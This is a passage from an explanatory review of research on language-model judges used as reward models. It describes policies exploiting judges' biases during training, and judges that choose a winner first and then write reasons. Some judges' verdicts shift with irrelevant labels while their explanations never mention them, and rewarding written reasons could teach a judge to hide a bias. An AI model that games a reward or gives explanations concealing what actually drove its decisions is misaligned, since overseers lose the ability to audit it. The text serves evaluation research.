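In the Qwen study, Rationale Consistency fell from 0.251 to 0.211 on HelpSteer3 and from 0.239 to 0.168 on creative writing, larger drops than Chen, Zhao and colleagues found in their own judge. Wang and colleagues also classified the reasons the judge gave. Before training, 93.6% cited specific evidence from the answers. After training, only 45.4% did, while 32.7% named a criterion without locating any fault, as in "the code has a logical error", and 21.8% were generic remarks, such as that one answer was more detailed.

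Wang and colleagues then had DeepSeek-R1 tag each reason for particular flaws. The most common was praise for one answer with no comparison to the other, which rose from 17.8% of reasons to 62.0%. They suggest that the judge often picks the winner first and then praises it. Reasons about style alone rose from 3.8% to 26.2%, and reasons that nobody could confirm or refute from the answers rose from 2.3% to 21.2%. Their explanation is that counting the characters in four advertisements, for example, takes effort and only occasionally changes the verdict, so a judge that skips the count loses almost no reward.

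These changes make traces harder to audit, whatever caused the verdicts. An auditor can check a claim that line 12 divides by zero by looking at line 12, but a claim that answer B is more detailed gives them little to check.

### Two judges with equal accuracy and different policies

Lai and colleagues tested whether rewards backed by poor reasons still train good policies. They used RRM-32B and the untrained Qwen3-14B, which have almost the same label accuracy: 74.7% and 74.1% on HelpSteer3, 88.5% and 87.9% on RewardBench 2, and 65.1% and 65.2% on PPE-Preference. But spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 is 59.0% for RRM-32B and 40.0% for Qwen3-14B, and the gaps on the other two benchmarks are similar.

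Each judge then supplied the reward for training a copy of the same policy, Qwen3-8B. For every prompt, the judge compared the policy's answer with one that another model had written in advance. The policy received +1 if its answer won and −1 if it lost. To discourage the policy from exploiting a judge's preference for length, an answer much longer than the other one also received −1, regardless of the verdict. The limit was 60% longer for short answers and tightened to 40% for long ones.

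The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy's average score on outside benchmarks in mathematics, programming, instruction following and general conversation also rose when Qwen3-14B was the judge, but it collapsed when RRM-32B was. The developers could not have predicted this collapse from the two judges' accuracy.

Lai and colleagues say that spurious correctness directly drives this kind of decline, as the policy learns to exploit features that the judge wrongly rewards. A comparison of two judges can't establish this, because RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B differ in starting model, size and training, any of which could make one of them easier to exploit.

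A broader comparison covered policies trained with seven judges. On HelpSteer3, the policies' average benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.947 with the judges' fidelity scores and 0.366 with their label accuracy. On the other two benchmarks, the correlations were 0.924 and 0.963 for fidelity, and 0.382 and 0.220 for label accuracy.

Seven judges are very few for a correlation, and these are not independent, since six are versions of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. The seventh is RRM-32B. Without it, the published figures give correlations on HelpSteer3 of 0.90 for the fidelity score and 0.81 for label accuracy. The fidelity score still has the higher correlation, as it does on RewardBench 2 (0.81 to 0.66) and PPE-Preference (0.92 to 0.65), but most of the large gap between the two measures depends on RRM-32B. That judge is important because an accuracy check would pass it, but a developer can't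 tell from one case how often such judges occur.

### Rewarding verdicts and reasons together

Both groups propose the same basic remedy, rewarding a judge only when both its verdict and its reasons are right. Lai and colleagues give a reward of 1 if the verdict is correct and the trace passes the grader's test, and 0 otherwise. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the references for the training data but was too expensive to use for grading every trace during training. The open model GPT-OSS-120B, which had agreed with Gemini more closely than three Qwen models had, graded the traces instead.

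Wang and colleagues use a graded reward, called average precision, that also depends on the order of the judge's reasons. It comes from search engine evaluation, where a relevant result counts for more near the top of the page. Whenever one of the judge's reasons matches a human point, the program calculates the fraction of reasons up to that rank that have matched. It then adds these fractions and divides the sum by the number of human points.

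Suppose the experts made four points and the judge's reasons at ranks 1 and 3 match two of them. At rank 1, one reason out of one has matched, which gives 1. At rank 3, two out of three have matched, which gives 0.667. The reward for the reasons is (1 + 0.667) / 4, or 0.417. If the same two matches had come at ranks 3 and 5, it would be (0.333 + 0.4) / 4, or 0.183. A judge therefore earns a higher reward by putting its most important reasons first. But reasons after the last match don't lower the reward, and their number has no fixed limit during training. The rule therefore also gives a judge some incentive to keep adding reasons that might match.

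The program then multiplies this number by the reward for the verdict, which is 1 or 0. The total reward is therefore 0 if the verdict is wrong or if none of the reasons match.

The four egg traces from the last section show the effect. The annotator had two complaints about answer B, its runny yolk and its second sentence. Trace 1 picks A for the yolk and trace 2 picks A for the sentence limit, so each matches one of the two complaints and earns 0.5. Trace 3 picks A because of a false claim about peeling, and trace 4 picks B, so both earn 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.25, so Group Relative Policy Optimization gives the traces advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. Under the verdict-only reward, the trace with the false claim about peeling had an advantage of +0.58. Now training discourages it as strongly as the wrong verdict. The judge can also keep learning from cases where all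 its verdicts are right, because the rewards still vary with the reasons.

Wang and colleagues also tried adding the two rewards instead of multiplying them, with a weight of 0.8 on the reasons and 0.2 on the verdict. A trace with a reasons score of 0.417 and the wrong verdict then earns 0.33, whereas multiplication would give it nothing. The judge trained on the sum had a slightly higher average accuracy on two benchmarks than the judge trained on the product (85.5% against 84.6%), so a developer choosing by accuracy would have picked it. But its reasons contradicted its verdict in 16.5% of cases, compared with 0.9% for the judge trained on the product and 7.8% for the one rewarded for reasons alone. The judge trained on the sum had learned to earn each part of the reward separately, without keeping its reasons and verdict consistent.

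Wang and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on the same data, once with a reward for verdicts alone and once with a reward that also covered reasons. They tested the models on RM-Bench and on JudgeBench, a set of hard questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. Including reasons raised the 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 84.9% to 87.1% on RM-Bench and from 75.7% to 82.0% on JudgeBench. The 14-billion-parameter model gained 3.1 and 9.1 points. On HelpSteer3, Rationale Consistency rose to 0.372, well above the model's 0.251 before any training, and 98.7% of its reasons now cited specific evidence.

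On creative writing, though, Rationale Consistency rose only from 0.239 in the untrained model to 0.253. Verdict-only training left it at 0.168. The judge had learned to find the faults that HelpSteer3's experts point out, but little of this carried over to new annotators and a new kind of task. An operator with a specialised service will probably need reference reasons from its own field. Wang and colleagues say that such annotation is expensive, and they don't present the method as ready for production at scale.

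They also trained a policy with each of the two larger judges and tested both policies on Arena-Hard v2, a benchmark of difficult user requests. On creative writing, the policy trained with the new judge scored 69.1% and the one trained with the verdict-only judge scored 62.0%, a gap well outside the margins of error. On hard prompts, they scored 21.2% and 19.1%, with overlapping margins.

Lai and colleagues found similar gains. Their method reduced Qwen3-14B's spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 from 46.9% under verdict-only training to 29.2%, and slightly raised label accuracy. Since Gemini 3 Pro wrote the training references and graded the test, the drop may partly reflect better imitation of Gemini. The policy results are more independent evidence. The policy averaged 53.9 over eight benchmarks before training, 59.4 after training with the verdict-only 14-billion-parameter judge, and 61.7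 after training with the one also trained on reasons. With the 8-billion-parameter judges, the averages were 57.6 and 59.7, respectively.

Almost all of the improvement over the starting policy came in open-ended conversation, where language models do the grading. On WildBench, a test built from real user requests, the score rose from 72.8 to 92.6. On the five benchmarks whose answers a program can check, the policy averaged 57.8 before training, 55.8 after training with the 14-billion-parameter verdict-only judge and 57.0 after training with the new one. Supervising the judge's reasons therefore reduced the loss in mathematics, science and code, but the policy still scored lower than before training.

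### Better reasons or better-written ones

A judge that learns to match reference reasons may have learned to judge by them or only to write them. Both methods grade only the text, so neither tests whether a trace is faithful to how the judge reached its verdict. The judge trained on added rewards wrote highly rated reasons but, in about one case out of six, chose the answer they counted against. Multiplying the rewards lowered that rate to 0.9%, which shows only that the text and the verdict now nearly always agree. They would also agree if the judge picked a winner first and then wrote a good case for it.

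The judges scored six to nine points higher on JudgeBench than other judges trained on the same pairs, which suggests that training changed more than the wording of their reasoning. Looking for specific faults probably helped them on many of those questions. But the stated faults may not decide every verdict, and an auditor can't tell from a single trace whether they decided that one.

Rewarding the written reasons could even make a bias harder to find. Suppose a judge tends to favor shorter answers. Under a verdict-only reward, a trace containing "A is shorter, so A wins" earns the same as one that discusses cooking times, if A is the right choice. Once the reward covers the reasons, the remark about length earns nothing and the discussion of cooking times earns full marks. The judge can get the higher reward by checking the cooking time, or by still favoring short answers but no longer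 mentioning length. Neither group tested which of these its judge had done.

A judge that earns this reward has probably done some checking, because it is hard to name the right fault in an answer without looking for it. But it may still choose an answer for its length. This kind of training rewards some explanations more than others, whether or not they describe how the judge reached its verdict. A low rate of spurious correctness is therefore weaker evidence about a judge that was trained on its reasons than about one that was not. Neither study tested whether changing an answer or editing a trace would change the verdict.

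## Whether the written reasoning determines the verdict

A judge that simply favours the shorter answer about cooking eggs can write the same trace as one that compared the cooking times. An auditor can't tell the two apart by reading the trace or checking it against the annotator's reasons, so they have to change something and run the judge again.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make this point about language models in general. When a model adjusts its answers to please each user, every reply can seem coherent. The fault appears only when someone compares its replies to users with different opinions. They write the simplest requirement of this kind as an invariance:

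f(g(x)) = f(x)

Here f is the model, x is the input and g is a change that should make no difference. For a judge, g might add a note that a professional cook wrote answer B.

### Four interventions

An auditor can change the input, the answers or the trace itself.

| Change | If the verdict changes | If the verdict stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Swap a label that should not matter, such as the author's profession | The label affected the verdict, and a trace that never mentions it leaves out a cause | This label did not decide this case, though another might |
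| Correct the fault that the trace cites | The fault helped to decide the verdict | Something else was enough to decide it |
| Insert an error into the trace and let the judge continue | The verdict depends on the text before it | The judge disregarded the text, or noticed the error and corrected it |
| Cut the trace short and force a verdict | The missing part mattered, or the judge was guessing | The judge did not need the missing part |

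A verdict can also change by chance if the judge generates text with some randomness, so the auditor has to rerun the unchanged case as well or turn the randomness off.

If editing the trace changes the verdict, that doesn't show that the judge normally relies on its written reasoning. If someone inserts "B is clearly the winner", the judge will probably pick B, even if it normally decides before it writes anything. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) notes that changing a judge's internal activations can likewise change the verdict without showing that the judge normally uses them.

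### Labels that should not matter

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) used labels to test judges on a new dataset of 1,000 summaries. They first compared summaries by a language model with summaries by older programs that copy sentences from the source. The judges chose the language model's version at least 970 times in 1,000, so a label could change few verdicts. For most of their tests, they therefore had one language model write both summaries as paraphrases of each other. Two people checked 100 pairs, and they called 94 and 92 of them ties, so a good judge should usually answer "Tie".

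Each judge saw the pairs under five conditions:

- **Blind:** no labels.
- **True:** summary 1 carries the label "LLM" (large language model) and summary 2 the label "TradML" (a traditional program), although a language model wrote both.
- **Flipped:** the two labels change places.
- **Placebo:** the summaries carry credible badges that contain no information.
- **Reveal-after:** the judge gives a verdict under flipped labels, then sees the "true" ones and can revise it.

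The judges were five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, run without randomness. All five are small and old by current standards. In the direct protocol, a judge gives its verdict and then explains it in a few sentences. The table shows how many times in 1,000 each judge chose summary 1.

| Judge, direct protocol | Blind | True | Flipped | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
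| Llama 3.1, 8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral, 7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr, 7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

No judge ever answered "Tie", though the instructions allowed it. Adding labels moved hundreds of verdicts, far more than sampling error could explain.

A judge that favours the label "LLM" should move towards summary 2 when the labels are swapped, but all five judges still moved towards summary 1. They may have been reacting to the presence of labels rather than their meaning. A preference for whichever summary comes first would also explain the shift, but Tapwal and colleagues say they randomised the order. They describe the flipped condition as "negligible anchoring" in their main results, but describe the same counts as strong anchoring in their appendix.

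The contradiction comes from their score for label influence. It compares each condition with the blind one and adds up the increases in the three possible outcomes (summary 1, summary 2 and tie):

label score = increase for the summary the label favours / sum of all increases

Flipped labels favour summary 2. Under them, Mistral's choices of summary 1 rose from 550 to 1,000, so the increase for summary 2 is zero and the score is 0, even though at least 450 verdicts changed. The score can also be high when a judge's totals hardly change. Under Proof-Before-Preference, the remedy that Tapwal and colleagues propose, Qwen's choices of summary 1 rose from 58 to 68 and its choices of summary 2 from 57 to 60 when the true labels appeared, which gives a score of 10 / 13, or 0.77.

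The raw counts are therefore a better guide than the scores, and some of the derived figures don't match the counts. According to one table, placebo labels turned 27% of Qwen's direct verdicts into ties, but the counts for that condition contain no ties.

When the labels changed after the first verdict, the direct judges revised 76% to 85% of their verdicts, but not necessarily because of the new labels' content. Mistral chose summary 1 every time under both flipped and true labels, yet it revised 76% of its verdicts when one set replaced the other. It may have treated the new information as a hint that its first answer was wrong. None of the five conditions tested this by having a judge reconsider without new labels.

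Labels also had little effect when the two texts were identical. The judges answered "Tie" at least 976 times in 1,000, even though the labels differed.

### Explanations that change when the verdict does not

Tapwal and colleagues also looked at the cases in which a judge gave the same verdict with and without labels, and measured how far its explanation had moved. A separate model turns each explanation into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a program calculates the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

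drift = (1 − cosine) / 2

On the drift measure, identical explanations score 0 and opposite ones score 1. Tapwal and colleagues report drift of 0.75 to 0.81 for all five judges and take this as evidence of substantial rewriting. But a drift of 0.75 means a cosine similarity of −0.5, which is unlikely for two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries. The same measure gave 0.08 to 0.28 in their other experiments. The higher figures may instead be the share of explanations whose drift passed some threshold, which is another quantity they define.

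A second measure is the share of explanations whose embedding lies closer to a description of the favoured label than to a description of the other one. This share was below half for every judge: about 0.43 for Mistral, 0.25 to 0.35 for Llama, and 0.10 or below for the other three. The differences between judges are hard to interpret, because even an explanation unrelated to either label must lie closer to one of them.

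### Proof-Before-Preference

Proof-Before-Preference is meant to stop a judge from choosing first and finding reasons later. The judge first writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, quoting the passages that support each note, and may not yet state a preference. The notes are then locked, and the judge uses only them to score each summary from 0 to 5 on every criterion. The totals decide the ranking, and the final justification must refer to the notes.

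In the egg example, a judge would have to record "Four minutes gives you a perfectly firm yolk!" as an error before scoring answer B's accuracy. It could not justify the score afterwards by calling exclamation marks unprofessional.

Tapwal and colleagues compared this with structured reasoning, in which the judge considers the same four criteria without locking anything. The table again shows how many times out of 1,000 the judge chose summary 1.

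| Judge | Structured: blind | True | Flipped | Placebo | Locked notes: blind | True | Flipped | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 97 | 680 | 683 | 540 | 34 | 39 | 39 | 39 |
| Llama 3.1 | 110 | 660 | 645 | 620 | 37 | 42 | 41 | 44 |
| Mistral | 206 | 920 | 898 | 880 | 93 | 90 | 91 | 97 |
| Qwen2.5 | 168 | 867 | 861 | 127 | 58 | 68 | 65 | 62 |
| Zephyr | 142 | 805 | 820 | 718 | 50 | 51 | 50 | 54 |

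Without labels, the structured judges called most pairs ties (71% to 84%), as the human checkers had. When the judges saw the true labels, they called only 8% to 22% of pairs ties, so criteria alone did not stop the labels from influencing their verdicts. With locked notes, the judges called 82% to 94% of pairs ties under every condition, and they revised only 5% to 22% of their verdicts in the reveal-after test.

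The locked notes also made verdicts less sensitive to padding when Tapwal and colleagues added redundant text to one summary. The padding moved 9% to 14% of verdicts towards the longer summary under structured reasoning, 4% to 11% under the direct protocol, and at most 2% with locked notes.

The differences are large, but it isn't clear that the lock produced them. In the published prompts, the structured judge's output puts the verdict before the explanation, just as the direct judge's does. If that is the whole prompt, the structured judge wrote its reasons too late for them to affect the verdict, and Proof-Before-Preference changed the order, the demand for quotations and the lock together. Order alone can matter. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), a test of models that review hardware designs, 15 responses gave a verdict first and then reached the opposite conclusion in the explanation. One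 model called a circuit correct, then wrote that the implementation was buggy. All 15 verdicts were correct when the reason came first.

The lock is also weaker than its name suggests. The published prompt tells the judge to score from the notes, but it still includes the summaries and labels the judge is supposed to ignore. The labels are also present while the judge writes the notes, so a judge biased towards summary 1 could check summary 2 more closely for faults, and the lock would carry that bias into the scores. A stricter version would hide the labels throughout and pass only the notes to the scoring step.

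A judge that always answered "Tie" would ignore every label but be useless for training a policy. Tapwal and colleagues can fairly count ties as a success here, because a tie was the right answer for most of these pairs. But the method also needs a test on pairs that differ in quality, and they don't specify which protocol the judges used in the comparison with older summarising programs.

### Cue invariance is not faithfulness

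Tapwal and colleagues start from a formal definition of a faithful explanation:

P(verdict | evidence, explanation) = P(verdict | evidence)

Under this equation, the explanation should add nothing to a prediction of the verdict once the evidence is known. This is a strange requirement for a judge that reasons before it decides. If the judge could write any of several traces from the same evidence and then follows the one it wrote, the trace predicts the verdict very well, and the equation fails because the reasoning determined the verdict.

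They test cue invariance instead of this equation, since nobody can observe all the evidence that a judge uses. Cue invariance requires the verdict and the explanation to stay the same when irrelevant labels change. They call it necessary but not sufficient for reliable explanations.

Stability when labels change is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for faithful reasoning. A judge that picks the shorter egg answer but writes about runny yolks would pass every label test, because length is a property of the answers, not the labels. Now suppose a judge switches to answer B when a label attributes it to a professional cook, and writes "I trust the cook on the timing." The verdict is wrong and depends on a label, but the trace accurately gives the reason, and it changed because the influence on the judge changed. The drift measure would penalise an accurate trace like this whenever the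 verdict stayed the same, for example if the judge wrote that the cook's advice made the decision closer.

A better test therefore records both whether the verdict changes and whether the written reasoning mentions the cause. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test of six judges, using 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of stories. When one factual answer was labelled as written in 2025 and the other as written in 1950, GPT-4o chose the first answer 30 percentage points more often if it had the 2025 label than if it had the 1950 label, but never mentioned the dates in its explanations. Claude 3 Haiku's verdicts shifted by 71 points on the stories, also with no mention of the dates. An earlier study, *The Silent Judge* (2025), likewise found shifts in verdicts and no acknowledgement in any condition.

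A date might reasonably count against a factual answer, since scientific knowledge changes, but that makes it harder to excuse judges for leaving the date out of their explanations. Some judges did mention it. On the factual questions, Qwen3-235B referred to the dates in 57% of its explanations and still shifted by 32 points, so mentioning the dates didn't remove the bias.

Conversely, the same model mentioned the author's supposed ethnicity in 46% of its explanations on factual questions, but its verdicts moved by only 3 points, in no consistent direction. Whether a trace mentions a label is therefore not a reliable sign of whether the label affected the verdict.

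These judges also gave the verdict before the reason. A reason written after the verdict can't have caused it and can at best describe what did, so the results don't transfer directly to judges such as RM-R1 that write a reasoning trace first.

### Removing, interrupting and replacing the reasoning

For judges that reason before giving a verdict, the simplest test is to remove the reasoning. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that judges became less consistent across most tests when they had to give a verdict without explaining it. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 without reasoning changed its verdict on 9.7% of the hard questions in JudgeBench when the two answers swapped places, compared with 1.4% to 2.6% for judges that think first. Writing a reasoning trace evidently affects verdicts on average, but that doesn't mean the particular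 reasons in the trace cause the effect.

Interrupting a judge's written reasoning can show when its verdict becomes fixed, but an auditor has to interrupt much earlier than the point where the judge prints the verdict. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examined 279 responses from a judge that writes its reasoning first and found that the probability of the printed verdict was never below 0.99998. The reasoning had already committed the judge to that verdict before it was printed.

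Most of the evidence from earlier points in the reasoning comes from models doing tasks other than judging responses. *Concise-9B* (2026) repeatedly read out a general reasoning model's current answer while it solved problems. In half of the traces, the answer stopped changing within the first 36% of the thinking, and the model then went on checking it. The later text didn't determine those answers, though the earlier text may have. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) studied a fact-checking model that fills in a whole response over several passes instead of writing from left to right. The model settled on its verdict in the first few passes, long before its justification was complete, whether the prompt asked for the verdict or the justification first. Most judges don't generate text this way, so the result is weak evidence about them.

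Early readings can mislead in several ways:

- A forced answer may not be a real opinion. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (2026) describes the usual method, which compares the probabilities of the two verdict letters even if the judge would have written neither at that point. The reading may then reflect a default, such as favouring the answer that comes first.
- A length limit can cut traces short by accident. In *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), a study of a general model, thinking seemed to reduce a certain error until an inspection of 35 runs without an answer showed that 31 had run out of room. With a higher limit, the benefit disappeared.
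- Cutting a trace removes useful information along with the reasoning. *CRoS* (2026) warns that a general reasoning model rewarded for changing its answer after a cut may learn to write less informative traces. A reward for reacting to inserted errors may similarly teach it not to correct itself.

An auditor can avoid some of these problems by changing the facts the trace cites instead of the trace itself. The clearest figures come from medicine, not from judging answers. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) asked models whether patients were eligible for clinical trials. When a model rejected a patient, the researchers edited the record so that the model's stated reasons no longer applied. GPT-5 reversed its decision in 59.5% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 65.0%. In the remaining cases, either the stated reasons did not fully explain the rejection or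 the edit was faulty.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) applied a similar idea to answers. For each criterion, a small model wrote one answer that met it and one that broke it, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model judged both. The judge's verdict followed the criterion in only 37.7% of 493 pairs, stayed the same in 44.4%, and moved the wrong way in 17.8%. A stronger judge would surely do better, but someone reading only this judge's written reasoning would have assumed it was applying the criterion.

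The most direct way to test a judge's reasoning is to replace it with reasoning from another run. Yuan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging in Latent Space*, did this with a generative reward model that reasons in lists of numbers instead of words. For 398 pairs, they changed one criterion in the rubric so that it favoured a chosen answer. This raised the log-odds of that answer (the natural logarithm of the odds that the judge picks it) by 4.58 on average. They then restored the original rubric but replayed the reasoning from the changed one, and the log-odds still rose by 2.75. Rewording the criterion without changing its meaning had a much smaller effect.

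The reasoning alone therefore accounted for a large part of the influence, multiplying the odds by about 16, compared with about 98 for the full change. The rest of the influence presumably passed directly from the rubric to the verdict, bypassing the trace. Yuan and colleagues' judge writes no text, so the result doesn't show that a readable trace works the same way, but a developer could run the same test on one. For example, the developer could give the egg judge its original instructions along with a trace written under the rule that extra tips are welcome. If the judge then switched to answer B, the trace would have caused the change.

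### Using a second model as the auditor

Running such tests on every verdict would be expensive, so a developer might instead have a second model read the traces and flag the bad ones. In *C²-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) measured how well models do this on mathematics. They took 450 solutions in which people had marked every step as correct, and replaced one step in the middle of each with a plausible step that didn't follow, such as "subtract 19x" for "add 19x". In the first test, the auditing model saw the solution up to the altered step and had to judge whether that step followed. In the second, it saw the whole solution and had to find the error. They also ran both tests on the original solutions to count false alarms. The figures are percentages.

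| Auditor | Catches a broken step | Flags a sound step | Flags a broken solution | Finds the exact step | Flags a sound solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7 | 11.4 | 89.3 | 57.6 | 54.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7 | 29.6 | 88.4 | 55.8 | 49.3 |
| o4-mini | 92.0 | 10.4 | 94.2 | 68.0 | 40.4 |

False alarms are the main difficulty. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 traces contain a broken step. An auditor with o4-mini's error rates would flag 94 of those and 364 of the 900 sound traces, so only about one flag in five would be correct. These models date from 2025 and newer ones should do better, but a live system would need a far lower rate of false alarms before anyone could act on each flag.

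The three auditors found missing steps even harder to detect, and tended to accept a solution as complete if it still read smoothly. Mittal and Arike deleted between 10% and 70% of the middle steps and asked the auditors to score completeness from 0 to 4. With 70% deleted, the auditors' average scores ranged from 2.9 to 3.3, compared with a reference score of 2.2 that GPT-4.1 assigned after seeing the deleted steps.

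A judge's trace would probably be harder to audit than a mathematical solution. The errors that o4-mini missed were in steps with fewer symbols and more ordinary language, and traces about tone or helpfulness are almost entirely ordinary language. Mittal and Arike also use "faithfulness" in a different sense, to mean that the written steps support the conclusion. An auditor that checked this perfectly would find no fault with the judge that picks the shorter egg answer and writes a sound trace about yolks.

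An auditor could instead look for traces that hide a known influence, but the result depends on the classifier used to find them. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three classifiers to 10,276 traces in which general reasoning models, not judges, had changed their answer to match a planted hint. A trace counted as faithful if it acknowledged the hint. A list of 38 search patterns classified 74.4% of the traces as faithful, compared with 82.6% for the same patterns backed by a panel of three language models and 69.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.

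The gap was widest for hints that invited the model to agree with someone's opinion. The panel method classified 97.3% of those traces as faithful, compared with 53.9% for Claude. Only the panel method accepted the trace in 883 cases, and only Claude did in 2. Young attributes this to the panel method accepting almost any mention of the hint, while Claude required the trace to treat the hint as a reason for the answer. For example, a trace that contains "the professor suggests C, but let me work it out" and then arrives at C would meet the panel method's standard but not Claude's.

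The choice of classifier also changed which models seemed most honest. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of twelve models under the panel method, at 98.9%, and seventh with Claude as the classifier, at 68.3%. An operator who compared two judges using figures from different studies could easily pick the wrong one.

A classifier can also be accurate overall while missing most of what it is meant to detect. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), another study of general models, a language model that checked reasoning traces for mentions of a hint agreed with human annotators in 80% of cases but found only 31% of the real mentions. Agreement could still be high because most traces contained no mention.

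In a label test, a program can count how often the verdict changed. The test needs a classifier only to judge whether the trace conceals the cause. On that question, a rate of zero, such as GPT-4o's for mentioning dates, is more reliable than an intermediate rate, because a trace that never mentions the label fails both the strict and the lenient standard.

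## What a judge's internal activations show

An auditor can swap labels or edit a trace and observe how the judge's output changes. If the judge's weights are public, the auditor can also examine its activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to its verdict. *Opening LLM Judges*, by Sourabrata Mukherjee and Sunayana Sitaram of Microsoft Research, does this for 64 open models. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) studies five models in more detail to find out why scores change with the answer format.

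Neither study covers written reasoning, because the judges gave their verdicts without writing any first. Mukherjee and Sitaram read each verdict from the probabilities that the judge assigned to the possible verdict words at one position. Feldhus and colleagues used rating prompts that end with "Rating:", so the next token is the score. The results therefore concern a gap between a judge's activations and its verdict, and don't yet show one between its written reasoning and its verdict.

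### Reading activations and changing them

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, often 30 to 60. Each token has a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, and every layer adds to these numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a probability for each possible next token. If a judge answers without writing any reasoning first, that next token is the verdict.

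A probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as its input. To train one, researchers run the judge on labelled pairs, record the activations h at a chosen layer, and fit a set of weights w and a constant b:

P(annotator prefers A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

The term w · h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. For example, if there are only two activations, 0.8 and −0.5, with weights of 2 and 1, and b = 0, the sum is 1.1 and the probability is 0.75. This training doesn't change the judge.

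A logit lens needs no training. It takes the activations of an earlier layer, skips the remaining layers, and applies the model's own final step for converting activations into token scores. Researchers can do this at every layer to find where the eventual verdict first scores higher than the alternatives.

Activation patching changes the activations instead of reading them. A researcher might run the judge on the two egg answers, run it again with their order swapped, then copy the activations at one layer from the second run into the first and let the remaining layers finish the computation. If the verdict switches, the copied activations were enough to switch it. Steering and ablation are related methods. Steering adds a chosen pattern to the activations, and ablation removes a component or a pattern.

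Probing and patching support different claims. If a probe correctly predicts from the egg judge's activations that the annotator prefers answer A, then the preference can be decoded from those activations. If patching the same layer switches the verdict, the activations there also influence the verdict. But the judge may not have used the decoded preference to choose A. The same activations could also encode that A is shorter, and the later layers might use only that. Mukherjee and Sitaram present evidence that preferences can be decoded and that activations influence verdicts, but they say they have not shown what the judge used.

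### Verdicts worse than chance

The main test uses the adversarial part of LLMBar, a benchmark of answer pairs in which the worse answer looks better, for example because it is longer or more polished. The test ran 50 judges on both answer orders and averaged the results to cancel any preference for the first or second position. The verdicts matched the human labels in 45.6% of cases, and 72% of the judges did worse than chance. On LLMBar's easy part, the same judges had a median accuracy of 89%. A probe on their activations for the adversarial pairs reached 84.6% accuracy.

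This comparison favors the probe, because it was trained on human labels for this benchmark and the judges were not. Always picking the shorter answer scores 79.9% on these pairs, so a probe could score well just by learning that shorter answers usually win. To test this, Mukherjee and Sitaram measured nine surface features, including length, position and formatting, and used regression to remove from the activations whatever those features could predict. A probe trained on the remainder scored 68.6%, against 50.7% for one trained on shuffled labels. On a subset of pairs balanced for length, the probe scored 68.4% and the verdicts 48.2%.

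A little over half of the probe's lead over chance remains after the controls. The activations hold information about quality that the verdicts don't reflect, but 68.6% is a fairer measure of it than 84.6%. Even the 68.6% may come partly from surface features other than the nine controlled for.

The labels themselves also help a lot. In a smaller comparison, four judges had an average accuracy of 43.7% on LLMBar before any training. With 256 human labels, a probe raised it to 77.4%, and LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, raised it to 88.1%. But in a separate test on one 24-billion-parameter judge, full fine-tuning lowered accuracy across four benchmarks from 70.0% to 65.9%, while a probe reached 75.3%. Mukherjee and Sitaram used a standard training recipe without adjusting it, and they don't claim that probes beat well-tuned training.

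### Where probes add little

The table shows average accuracy, in percent, for the 50 judges on eight benchmarks. The "length only" column is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the lengths of the answers. The small probe receives one logit-lens reading per layer, and the full probe receives a compressed version of the activations.

| Benchmark | Length only | Verdict, both orders | Small probe | Full probe |
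|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96 | 68.4 | 84.0 | 90.7 |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 80 | 45.6 | 75.8 | 84.6 |
| RewardBench, easy | 77 | 81.5 | 86.8 | 87.9 |
| MT-Bench | 62 | 69.7 | 73.9 | 75.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 59 | 61.6 | 62.3 | 63.1 |
| JudgeBench | 52 | 54.5 | 54.0 | 54.8 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 51 | 60.8 | 62.2 | 64.7 |
| HH-RLHF | 49 | 58.2 | 56.3 | 55.5 |

The large gains are on the benchmarks where length predicts the label. On Chatbot Arena, a set of real users' preferences, even the full probe adds only 1.5 points over running the judge twice. On HH-RLHF, a set of helpfulness and harmlessness preferences, both probes do worse than the verdicts. Across the eight benchmarks, the length-only score and the small probe's gain over a single verdict have a rank correlation of 0.90. Mukherjee and Sitaram suggest reading activations only if the length-only score is about 75% or higher.

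They interpret this as evidence that probes help when surface features mislead the judge. That may be right, but a probe can easily learn the same features. On RewardBench 2, the length-only classifier beats both probes, so much of the apparent gain there could come from length. The controlled result on LLMBar is stronger evidence than the correlation.

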